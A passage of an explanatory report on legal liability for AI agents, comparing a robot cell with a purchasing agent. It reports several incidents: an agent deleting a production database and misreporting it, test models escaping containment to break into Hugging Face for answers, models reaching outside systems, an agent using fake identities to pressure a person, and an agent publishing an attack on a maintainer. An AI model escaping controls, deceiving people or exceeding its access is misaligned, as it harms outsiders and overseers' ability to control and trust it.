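The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked" when database searches came back empty. An investigator should give this little weight, because a model's account of its earlier actions is newly generated text, and this agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. SaaStr offers a more useful explanation for that mistake, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

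Public incident databases can introduce errors. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes "permanent data loss", although SaaStr recovered its data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, an agent harmed a company that had never chosen to use it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

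Hugging Face rebuilt the affected systems, replaced the credentials, hired outside investigators and informed law enforcement. It also used AI to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Hugging Face could tell from the logs what the intruder had done but not whose model it was.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking skills. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had placed them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

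Both companies say they detected the activity themselves. OpenAI's security team noticed it internally, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two companies made contact. OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. It shut down the prototype and asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to assess the models' behaviour independently.

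OpenAI's later technical report describes the models' actions as "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It also lists two earlier warnings. In May, agents used an internal software service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July, agents compromised the same service and caused an outage. Factory managers would probably treat the second event as a near miss and stop the tests until someone understood it.

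It is unclear whether SB 53 required a report. Nobody was hurt, so the most relevant category is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue about whether they used deception and whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

### Incidents at other organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting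 harm or stolen data, accepted full responsibility, and suspended hacking tests that might reach the public internet.

The cause was partly different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, had left the internet connection open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. A technician makes a similar mistake by wrongly assuming that someone else has locked off the power.

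On 6 August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration during tests by Irregular, which said this was the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. That makes it a common-cause failure across two developers, like the overheating that can disable both of a saw's contactors.

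The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed another case that week. It had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and one agent created fake online identities to pressure a real person into approving harmful code. The institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

Anthropic's follow-up shows how difficult it is to investigate an incident by recreating it. Anthropic ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated copy of one of its three incidents. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but still at "concerning rates". In every such case, the model had stated before acting that its environment was simulated. The models were right, so the experiment can't establish what they would have done if they had believed the systems were real.

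### Explanations of the break-in

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September 2026. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel gives two explanations. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one, in the panel's view, is the way developers now train agents. An agent trained this way may pursue aims that nobody gave it, deliberately disobey safety instructions and conceal its actions.

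Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. It recommends adapting incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from fields such as aviation and medicine, but warns that these may not be enough.

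Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model. They think this makes a company's conduct look like a technical mystery and sidelines established corporate liability.

They are right that an investigation should not stop at the model. OpenAI chose to turn off safeguards, relied on an isolated environment that did not hold, and had seen trouble in the same service days or weeks before. But the model's behaviour still needs explaining, because a company that fixes only its network will face the same problem the next time a barrier has a flaw. OpenAI's report includes lessons for both security and training, which is a sensible division. (The break-in also prompted proposals for new liability and insurance rules.)

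The European Commission has made its own inquiries about the break-in, but the AI Act complicates its position by exempting much of the research and testing developers do before putting a model on the market. The exemption might cover the unreleased prototype, even though the harm occurred outside the company.

### When a test harms an outsider

An engineer testing a new program for System A keeps everyone outside the fence. A faulty program may make the arm smash a box or bend a fence panel. The people nearby know a test is under way, and the fence is just as strong whatever program the arm runs. The engineer can safely learn how the arm fails because the failure stays inside the cell.

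OpenAI's barrier was software, and the test measured how well the models could find weaknesses in software, so a more capable model was more likely to get through. The equivalent at the plant would be to measure a robot arm's strength by having it push against the fence that protects visitors. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test, did not know about it, and had to detect the intrusion and repair its systems.

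A developer that turns off a model's safeguards for a test needs several barriers that do not share a weakness, and someone watching the test who can cut the connection. The developer should also decide beforehand how to find and warn any outsiders the test might affect. Waiting for complaints is not enough, because Anthropic's review found incidents that the victims had not noticed.

System B's integrator faces a smaller version of the problem. A test order sent to a real supplier could start the production of parts that nobody wants. To avoid this, the integrator can test with a copy of the database, a payment card with no money on it, and an e-mail server that delivers only to test addresses. This makes the test less realistic, but the trade-off is sometimes worthwhile. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live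 web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on real websites.

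## When the maker pays for a defective product

If a machine hurts someone, that person can often claim compensation from its maker under strict product liability. A court that decides such a claim works through six questions:

1. Is the thing that caused the harm a product?
2. Who counts as its manufacturer?
3. Was it defective?
4. Did the defect cause the harm?
5. Does the law cover this kind of loss?
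6. Does the manufacturer have a defence?

For a robot cell, most of the answers are usually easy. For an agent, lawyers can argue about nearly all of them.

### A death at a Ford plant

On 25 January 1979, an automatic vehicle struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant used these vehicles to fetch castings from tall racks. The system was working badly that day, so Williams climbed into the racks to get the parts himself while the vehicles were still running.

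His family sued the system's maker, a division of Litton Industries, for negligence, arguing that the company had designed the system badly and failed to warn people about the danger of working in the racks. In August 1983, a jury awarded them $10 million.

A storage machine is a product, and the cause of death was clear, so the argument was about the design and the warnings. Like many of the workers in Layne's later records, Williams had entered the machine's space because it wasn't working properly. A maker that can foresee this should guard against it, for example by fitting a gate that cuts the power. Because this was a negligence claim, the family also had to show that the maker had been careless. A strict liability claim would not have required that, but it would have involved much of the same evidence about the machine.

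### The American tests for a defect

American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. The definitions below follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many state courts use.

| Kind of defect | Test | Example in System A | Example in System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | One light curtain leaves the factory with a bad solder joint | The integrator installs another customer's permissions by mistake |
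| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | The curtain is too close to the arm | The agent can close safety checks |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The manual does not mention that a worn brake lengthens the stopping time | The integrator knows that the agent misreads ambiguous notes but does not tell the plant |

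Only the manufacturing test is fully strict. The design and warning tests depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, which brings them close to negligence. Some states also use an older design test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

An agent's mistakes rarely meet the test for a manufacturing defect. Every copy of a model is the same, so a copy that orders the wrong bearing usually matches its design exactly. If a claimant could prove a manufacturing defect by arguing that the developer never intended the model to choose wrong bearings, every error would count as one, and the developer would be guaranteeing that the model never errs. Most claims about agents will therefore have to allege defects in design or warnings.

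### AI software as a product in US courts

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American judges have disagreed about whether it covers software. In 2023, in two large groups of lawsuits over social media in California, a state judge rejected the product claims, while a federal judge examined the apps feature by feature and allowed some of the claims to continue.

A federal court took a similar approach to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned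 the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model.

The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other courts are free to disagree with Conway.

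Her distinction would matter for System B. An agent's permission to close safety checks is part of its design, so a claim about that permission looks much like the claim about age checks. A false message that the robot cell has no power is harder to classify, because the harm comes from what the words mean. The injured technician would do better to argue that the integrator should have restricted the agent to fixed templates.

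Whether software counts as a product is hardly in question when it is part of a physical product. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash in 2019, in which the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot system and reaching for his phone. The verdict against Tesla was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge upheld it in February 2026. Tesla blamed the driver, but nobody disputed that the car was a product. If System A's integrator added an AI model to plan the arm's movements, an injured worker could likewise rely on the arm being a product.

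### Products and manufacturers under the European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product, whether the software runs on a customer's own computer or in the cloud. The preamble gives AI systems as an example of software. Under the Directive, Garcia would not have had to argue that software is a product.

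The Directive has two important exceptions. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but if System B's integrator builds such software into an agent and sells it, the integrator is liable for the software's defects. The European Union also states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. The worker's complaint about a false maintenance record is probably better treated as a complaint about the program that wrote it, but an integrator could dispute this, much as in *Garcia*, by arguing that the record is only information.

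"Manufacturer" also has a wide meaning. It includes a company that develops a product, has someone else make it, makes it for its own use, or puts its own name on someone else's product. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French AI news outlet ActuIA, points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand therefore counts as the manufacturer.

For System B, the manufacturer would be the integrator. The model's developer can also be liable, because a model counts as a component even though it isn't physical. If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, the injured person can also claim against the importer, which could help when the model's developer is American.

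When several companies are liable for the same harm, each can owe the injured person the full amount. If a worker's losses come to €200,000, the worker can collect all of it from the integrator, which may then try to recover a share from the developer. No contract between the companies can reduce what the worker receives. But an integrator can agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software firm. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Germany and Slovakia left the rule allowing this waiver out of their draft laws. Germany considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

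A developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lies in the integrator's design or instructions. The developer has a good argument if the integrator gave the model permission to close safety checks, but a much weaker one if the model picks wrong part numbers even though the integrator set everything up properly.

#### When the new rules begin

The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the EU corrected the original text, which gave a date one day later. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers a robot cell installed in 2025. It also imposes strict liability but gives claimants less help with evidence.

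A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules. The European Union applies this to software updates and to an AI system's continuous learning. System B gets a new model every three months, so it could soon come under the new rules, but only if a new model creates or increases a risk and the integrator did not plan for the change in the original risk assessment.

Member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since become at least the fourth to finish. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria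 had published a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

The delay matters because a directive generally binds governments rather than private companies. In a country without a new law, an injured worker would usually have to rely on the old one, although judges must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### What "defective" means for a system that sometimes errs

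Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations that count are those of the public at large, so a plant manager used to mistakes does not lower the standard. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of other products that people will connect to the product. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so.

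That last point makes light curtains a simple case. System A's stop function meets its target if it fails dangerously once in about 556 years. Even if it meets that target, a worker whose hand is in the cell when it fails can still claim, because the curtain did not do the only thing it was for.

Nobody expects a purchasing agent to be right every time, so a single mistake does not show that the agent is defective. A court needs something to compare the agent with. Suppose the agent makes 50 serious errors a year, 5 of which are false entries for safety checks, while a human planner doing the same work would make 80, only one of which would be a false entry.

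**Comparison with a person** gives different results depending on which errors are counted. The agent makes 38 per cent fewer errors overall but five times as many of the kind that could kill someone. If the claim is about an injury after a false entry, only the second figure is relevant. Even an agent that matched the planner on false entries might be defective, since machines often prevent mistakes that people make. For example, a fence is normally more dependable than a guard watching the opening, so a fence that failed as often as a guard could still be defective.

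**Comparison with a safer design** is more useful because it identifies what the integrator should have done. The integrator could have removed the agent's permission to close light-curtain checks. If technicians do 60 checks a year and need a minute to close each one, this would add one hour of work a year at the plant, so leaving the permission in place would be hard to defend.

This comparison works less well for errors inside the model. If the agent confuses two bearings, the claimant may be able to point to a newer model that does not. Under European Union law, however, a product is not defective merely because someone later sells a better one. A retrained model may also make different mistakes, so the claimant would have to show that it was safer overall, or at least in the way that mattered.

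The Directive's own standard is what users may expect. This suits familiar products, but the public has few settled expectations of agents. A manufacturer also can't lower the standard just by listing everything that might go wrong. A warning in the integrator's manual that "the agent may make mistakes" would not excuse a false safety record. It might carry more weight for a wrong bearing that any technician would notice before fitting it.

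A court will probably combine these comparisons. For the false entry, they all support finding a defect, because a safer design was inexpensive and nobody expects maintenance software to mark a test complete when it never took place.

The Directive also covers products that learn after sale. Courts must consider how this ability affects safety, and the preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Suppose System B stores a note that a supplier's substitutes always fit, and later orders a substitute brake part that fails. The integrator could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had programmed the note.

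### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the harm, and that the defect caused the harm. When the product is an AI agent, the companies being sued hold most of the evidence.

The European Union therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. For System B, this could include the model's version, its instructions and the record of its tool calls. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. They can also order a company to present technical material in an understandable form. Inside Privacy reports that Denmark's draft allows courts to order new documents that organise existing information, while Finland's covers only how existing evidence is presented.

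In some situations, the court must presume part of the claim unless the defendant disproves it.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant does not disclose the evidence it has to |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
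| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, but the claimant shows that what remains to be proved is likely |

The last presumption was clearly written with AI in mind. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the model works.

It is uncertain how far this will help. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, notes that the Directive does not define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty". Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although the preamble says the aim is to avoid this. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to set a lower threshold for difficulty, which may conflict with the Directive because member states are not free to vary it. The same accident could therefore lead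 to a stronger claim in Sweden than in Germany, at least until judges settle the matter.

### Defences and control after sale

A manufacturer of physical goods can often avoid liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after it sold the product. The maker of System A's light curtain could use this defence if a forklift had damaged the curtain a month before the accident.

The defence is much weaker for software. Under the Directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer cannot use the defence if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update in March makes System B more likely to close unfinished checks, the integrator is liable even if the agent worked perfectly when the plant bought it in January. The position is different if the integrator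 supplies a safety update and the plant never installs it.

The "development risk" defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An integrator would find it hard to rely on this defence when a language model creates a false record, because researchers have known for years that these models misread text and invent facts. The test is objective, so finding no errors in 3,000 tasks would not be enough if more testing could have revealed the problem. Finland does not allow this defence at all, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for most products.

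When a defective product injures someone, a third party's contributing mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce it, although under European Union rules manufacturers may have to foresee that a machine's user will lose concentration.

A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the responsible party. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A robot cell can easily run for longer than ten years. A substantial modification restarts the period, but an ordinary update does not.

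### Three claims against the makers

The following claims assume that the new rules apply and that the plant bought both systems.

| Question | System A's arm injures a worker | System B closes a safety check that nobody did, and the arm injures a worker | System B orders €180,000 of useless parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Integrator and light-curtain maker | Integrator, perhaps also the model's developer | Integrator, perhaps also the model's developer |
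| Defect | Almost certain | Disputed | Likely |
| Cause | Clear | Disputed | Clear |
| Covered loss | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Defence | Possible if the fault arose after sale | Difficult while the integrator controls the software | Not needed |

#### The arm injures a worker

Suppose a fault inside the light curtain makes it signal that the beams are clear when an operator's hand has broken them. The arm keeps moving and crushes the operator's wrist.

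An engineer can reproduce the light curtain's failure the next day with a test rod. The curtain has obviously malfunctioned, so the court can presume it was defective. A crushed wrist is a typical result of a light curtain failing, so the court can also presume that the defect caused the injury. The operator can claim from both the curtain's maker and the integrator that built it into the cell, without knowing whether either was careless.

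The claim would be harder to win if a technician had bypassed the curtain with a wire. The curtain itself would still work, and the integrator would blame the technician. The operator would have to argue that the cell was defective because its controller could not detect the bypass, which would make the case closer to the design dispute over Williams's death.

#### The agent closes a safety check

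In the accident from the hazard analysis, a technician forgot such a wire, the technician's note led the agent to close the test and its reminder, and the arm injured an operator. We assume here that the integrator had never removed the agent's permission to close safety checks.

The injury is clearly a covered loss. To prove a defect, the operator could argue that the model misread the note or that the agent should never have had the permission. The second argument is better because it does not depend on how the model works, and the integrator could have used a safer design at almost no cost. A defendant could also answer the first argument by saying that the note was ambiguous and a person might have misread it.

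Causation is harder to prove because the agent did not move the arm or leave the wire in place. The operator has to show that someone would probably have done the test if the reminder had stayed. The plant's records could settle this. If technicians finished 57 of the last 60 open checks before the end of the shift, the operator very likely would not have been hurt without the false entry. If they finished only 20, the operator would probably have been hurt anyway.

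The presumptions help less with System B than with the arm. A crushed hand is not a typical result of faulty purchasing and scheduling software, so the court may not presume the cause on that basis. Few mandatory safety rules apply to an agent like System B, so there are also few that the integrator could have broken. The operator would probably have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult, and would still have to show that a defect and a causal link were likely.

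Logs would be very useful. The court presumes a defect if the integrator has logs and refuses to disclose them, but an integrator that never kept any may have nothing to disclose. European Union law also presumes a defect where a product lacks legally required logging, but System B is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act would not require its logs. An integrator that keeps poor records could therefore be in a better position than a careful one. A judge might respond by accepting more readily that the operator faces excessive difficulty.

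The technician's mistake does not let the integrator off. If the agent was defective and helped cause the injury, the integrator owes the operator full compensation. (Whether the operator can also claim from the plant is a matter for the rules on employers.)

#### The agent orders useless parts

Suppose an update accidentally turns off System B's spending limits. A planner asks for 3 bearings at €600 each, and the agent orders 300 for €180,000. The bearings are made to order, so the supplier refuses to take them back.

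This is in some ways the clearest of the three cases, because the limits existed to prevent exactly this, the integrator's own update disabled them, and the order is on record. The plant still has no claim under the Directive, for two separate reasons. It is a company, and only natural persons can claim. It also suffered pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property. The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data, but it expressly leaves pure economic loss to other areas of law.

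The plant also could not recover under the Directive if one of the bearings broke and wrecked the conveyor, because the Directive excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. It also excludes professional data, so it would not have covered the business records in Replit's deleted database even if they had been permanently lost. A self-employed mechanic who used the same agent would count as a natural person, but could not recover the price of the unwanted bearings either.

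American product law leads to a similar result. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a business cannot use product liability to recover purely economic losses when a product damages only itself. Most states have a comparable "economic loss rule".

The usual justification is that businesses can protect themselves by contract. The plant can negotiate with its integrator over who pays for a mistaken order, but an operator who reaches into the cell has had no such chance with the maker of the light curtain. Strict liability for lost money could also be almost unlimited, because one stopped conveyor might delay dozens of customers.

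This reasoning is fair for a large plant with lawyers, but less fair for customers who have to accept standard terms. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. Those customers are natural persons, but the Directive does not cover their lost money.

The exclusion also affects agents much more than robots. The typical accident in a robot cell injures someone, and the law covers injuries well. Most of System B's 50 serious errors a year would lead to wrong parts and wasted money, losses the law doesn't cover at all. Product liability therefore gives the integrator a strong reason to prevent the rare false safety entry but very little reason to prevent everyday mistakes.

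### Harm during testing before release

Suppose System A's integrator tests a new cell in its own workshop, and the arm injures a visitor. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The integrator has done neither, so the visitor would need another kind of claim, such as negligence. The visitor would face a similar obstacle in the United States, where strict product liability generally requires a commercial sale.

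The law is less certain for an AI developer that tests a model on the internet. The European Union defines putting a product into service as its first use "in the Union in the course of a commercial activity", if the product was not on the market before. Someone harmed by a test could argue that testing a model for a business counts as commercial use. The definition of a manufacturer supports this argument because it includes companies that make products for their own use.

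The developer could answer that a test is part of making the product and comes before its first real use. If the test ran on computers outside Europe, the developer could add that the use was not "in the Union", even if the damage occurred there. These seem the more natural readings, so the Directive probably does not cover most harm from tests before release. Courts have not yet decided this because the rules are only now taking effect.

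Hugging Face would have had a further problem claiming compensation for the July break-in, because it is a company and the intruders reached professional data. If a test destroyed a private person's family photographs, the loss would be covered, but that person would still have to show that the model had been put into service.

Some European politicians want to close this gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, says that several members of the European Parliament see a need for new rules when companies' experiments cause harm. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to revive AI liability legislation. People harmed by a test can still sue for negligence under national law, but they would have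 to find out how the developer set up the test and show what it did wrong.

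## When the business or person using the system pays

If System A's arm injures an operator, the operator may have a claim against the companies that made the cell. But the plant that runs the cell is the operator's employer, and employers have their own duties regardless of who built the machine.

### Injuries at work

In the United States, OSHA requires employers to protect operators with at least one method of guarding, such as a fence or a light curtain. For repairs, employers must have a written lockout procedure, inspect it at least once a year and train the technicians who use it. European Union law similarly requires employers to choose suitable equipment, maintain it and train the people who work with it.

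An employer that breaks these rules may have to pay a fine to the government. The injured worker's money usually comes instead from workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that most US states introduced in the 1910s. The worker does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In return, the worker generally cannot sue the employer, although most states make an exception for deliberate harm.

The scheme typically pays medical bills and about two thirds of lost wages, up to a limit, but nothing for pain. Suppose an operator earns $900 a week, misses 20 weeks of work and has medical bills of $30,000. The insurer pays the bills and $12,000 of the $18,000 in lost wages. To get the other $6,000 and anything for pain, the operator has to sue someone other than the employer, usually the machine's maker. If the maker pays $100,000, the employer's insurer can normally claim back the $42,000 it paid.

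This bar on suing the employer helps explain why Robert Williams's family sued Litton, which made the storage system, and not Ford. Germany's accident insurance resembles the American scheme, but in England an injured worker can sue the employer for negligence. English employers must carry insurance for such claims.

Workers' compensation also covers an operator whom the arm injures after System B wrongly closes a light-curtain check, because the injury happened at work. This is true whether the cause was a worn brake, a forgotten wire or a language model.

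### Outsiders have no such scheme

Workers' compensation is possible because an employer knows who its workers are and pays premiums based on their wages and the risks of their jobs. System B can send a message to anyone with an e-mail address, and the resulting loss could be ten wasted minutes or a warehouse of unwanted bearings. Nobody has paid premiums to cover those people and no table sets their compensation, so each of them has to find a legal claim that fits.

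| What System B does | Who loses | Possible claim against the plant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a visiting technician that a live robot cell has no power | The technician | Negligence | Proving that the plant should have prevented the message |
| Orders 300 bearings instead of 3 | The supplier, if the plant refuses to pay | Contract | Whether the supplier should have noticed the mistake |
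| Tells a supplier to expect a large order, so the supplier buys steel | The supplier | Negligent misstatement | Whether it was reasonable to rely on the message |
| Publishes a false claim that a supplier's parts are dangerous | The supplier | Defamation | Proving fault, where the law requires it |

The visiting technician is in the best position of the four. Workers' compensation from the technician's own employer covers the injury, and the technician can usually sue the plant as well, because the plant is not the employer.

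### Negligence in choosing, limiting and supervising an agent

A deployer such as the plant could be careless by choosing an agent without asking for test results, giving it an unlimited purchasing account, or ignoring a technician's complaint that a check closed itself. Ignoring the complaint would probably be the hardest to defend, because the plant would have known about the problem.

American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was necessary by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent, an approach that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

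*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose fixed templates for messages to technicians would cost the plant €2,000 a year. Without them, there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that a false message about power causes a €2 million injury. The expected loss is €4,000 a year, so the plant should have used the templates.

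The problem is that nobody has measured the 1 in 500 figure. The plant could point to 3,000 test tasks without a false message, but that result could still mean as many as 50 false messages a year. A judge would more likely ask whether the danger was obvious and the precaution cheap, and in this case both are true.

The plant could also argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular message. Other scholars, whom Yao discusses, reply that courts can ask whether mistakes of this general kind were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but adds that it does not show how to divide fault among several companies.

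One incident in Yao's paper shows how little supervision some users provide. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, answer comments and write blog posts, and reportedly had not read the post before it appeared. The operator never asked for an attack, but could easily have required approval for any post about a named person.

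In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and they kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. A New York judge blamed them for failing to check what ChatGPT wrote and fined them and their firm $5,000. The fine was a penalty for misconduct in court, not compensation, but a judge in a negligence case could reason in much the same way.

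The standard of reasonable care will probably become stricter. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are firmer.

However, negligence has a gap similar to the one in product liability, because courts are reluctant to award compensation for pure economic loss. A supplier that has lost only money will usually do better with a claim based on a contract or a false statement.

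### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a false statement by a company's AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

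The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because customers have no reason to know which part of a website is accurate.

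Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The calculation contains two ten-dollar slips, both in the airline's favour.)

The ruling is persuasive on its main point but carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in an e-mail to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked or supply the contract terms that it claimed protected it, so a better-prepared company might do better.

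Suppose System B sends a supplier a message that the plant will need 300 bearings a month, and the supplier buys steel to make them. The supplier can argue, like Moffatt, that the message came through the plant's own channel. But the supplier is a business that may know it is dealing with an AI agent, and a judge might expect it to check with a person before spending a large sum.

### Actual and apparent authority

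A company can make a contract only through people or machines. When a person makes a contract for a company, the rules on legal agents determine whether the company has to honour it. The person needs authority to act for the company, which is called the "principal".

**Actual authority** covers what the principal has permitted. If the plant tells its human buyer to spend at most €5,000 per order, the buyer has no actual authority to place a €20,000 order.

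**Apparent authority** depends on what the principal has led the other side to believe. If the plant gave the buyer the title of purchasing manager and has paid several of the buyer's large orders before, a supplier that doesn't know about the limit can hold the plant to the €20,000 order. The plant may still discipline the buyer for exceeding the limit.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not a legal agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. A legal agent also owes the principal loyalty and may have to compensate the principal for exceeding its authority. A language model cannot consent in the legal sense, and it has no money to pay compensation.

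This doesn't help the plant get out of contracts its agent made, and may make that harder. When a human buyer exceeds a limit, the plant can argue that the buyer had neither actual nor apparent authority. If the agent is only an instrument, the supplier can reply that the plant placed the order itself, using software.

### Contracts that software makes

Around 2000, American legislators addressed whether programs can form contracts, though they had much simpler programs in mind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, and New York has its own version. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or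 read its terms.

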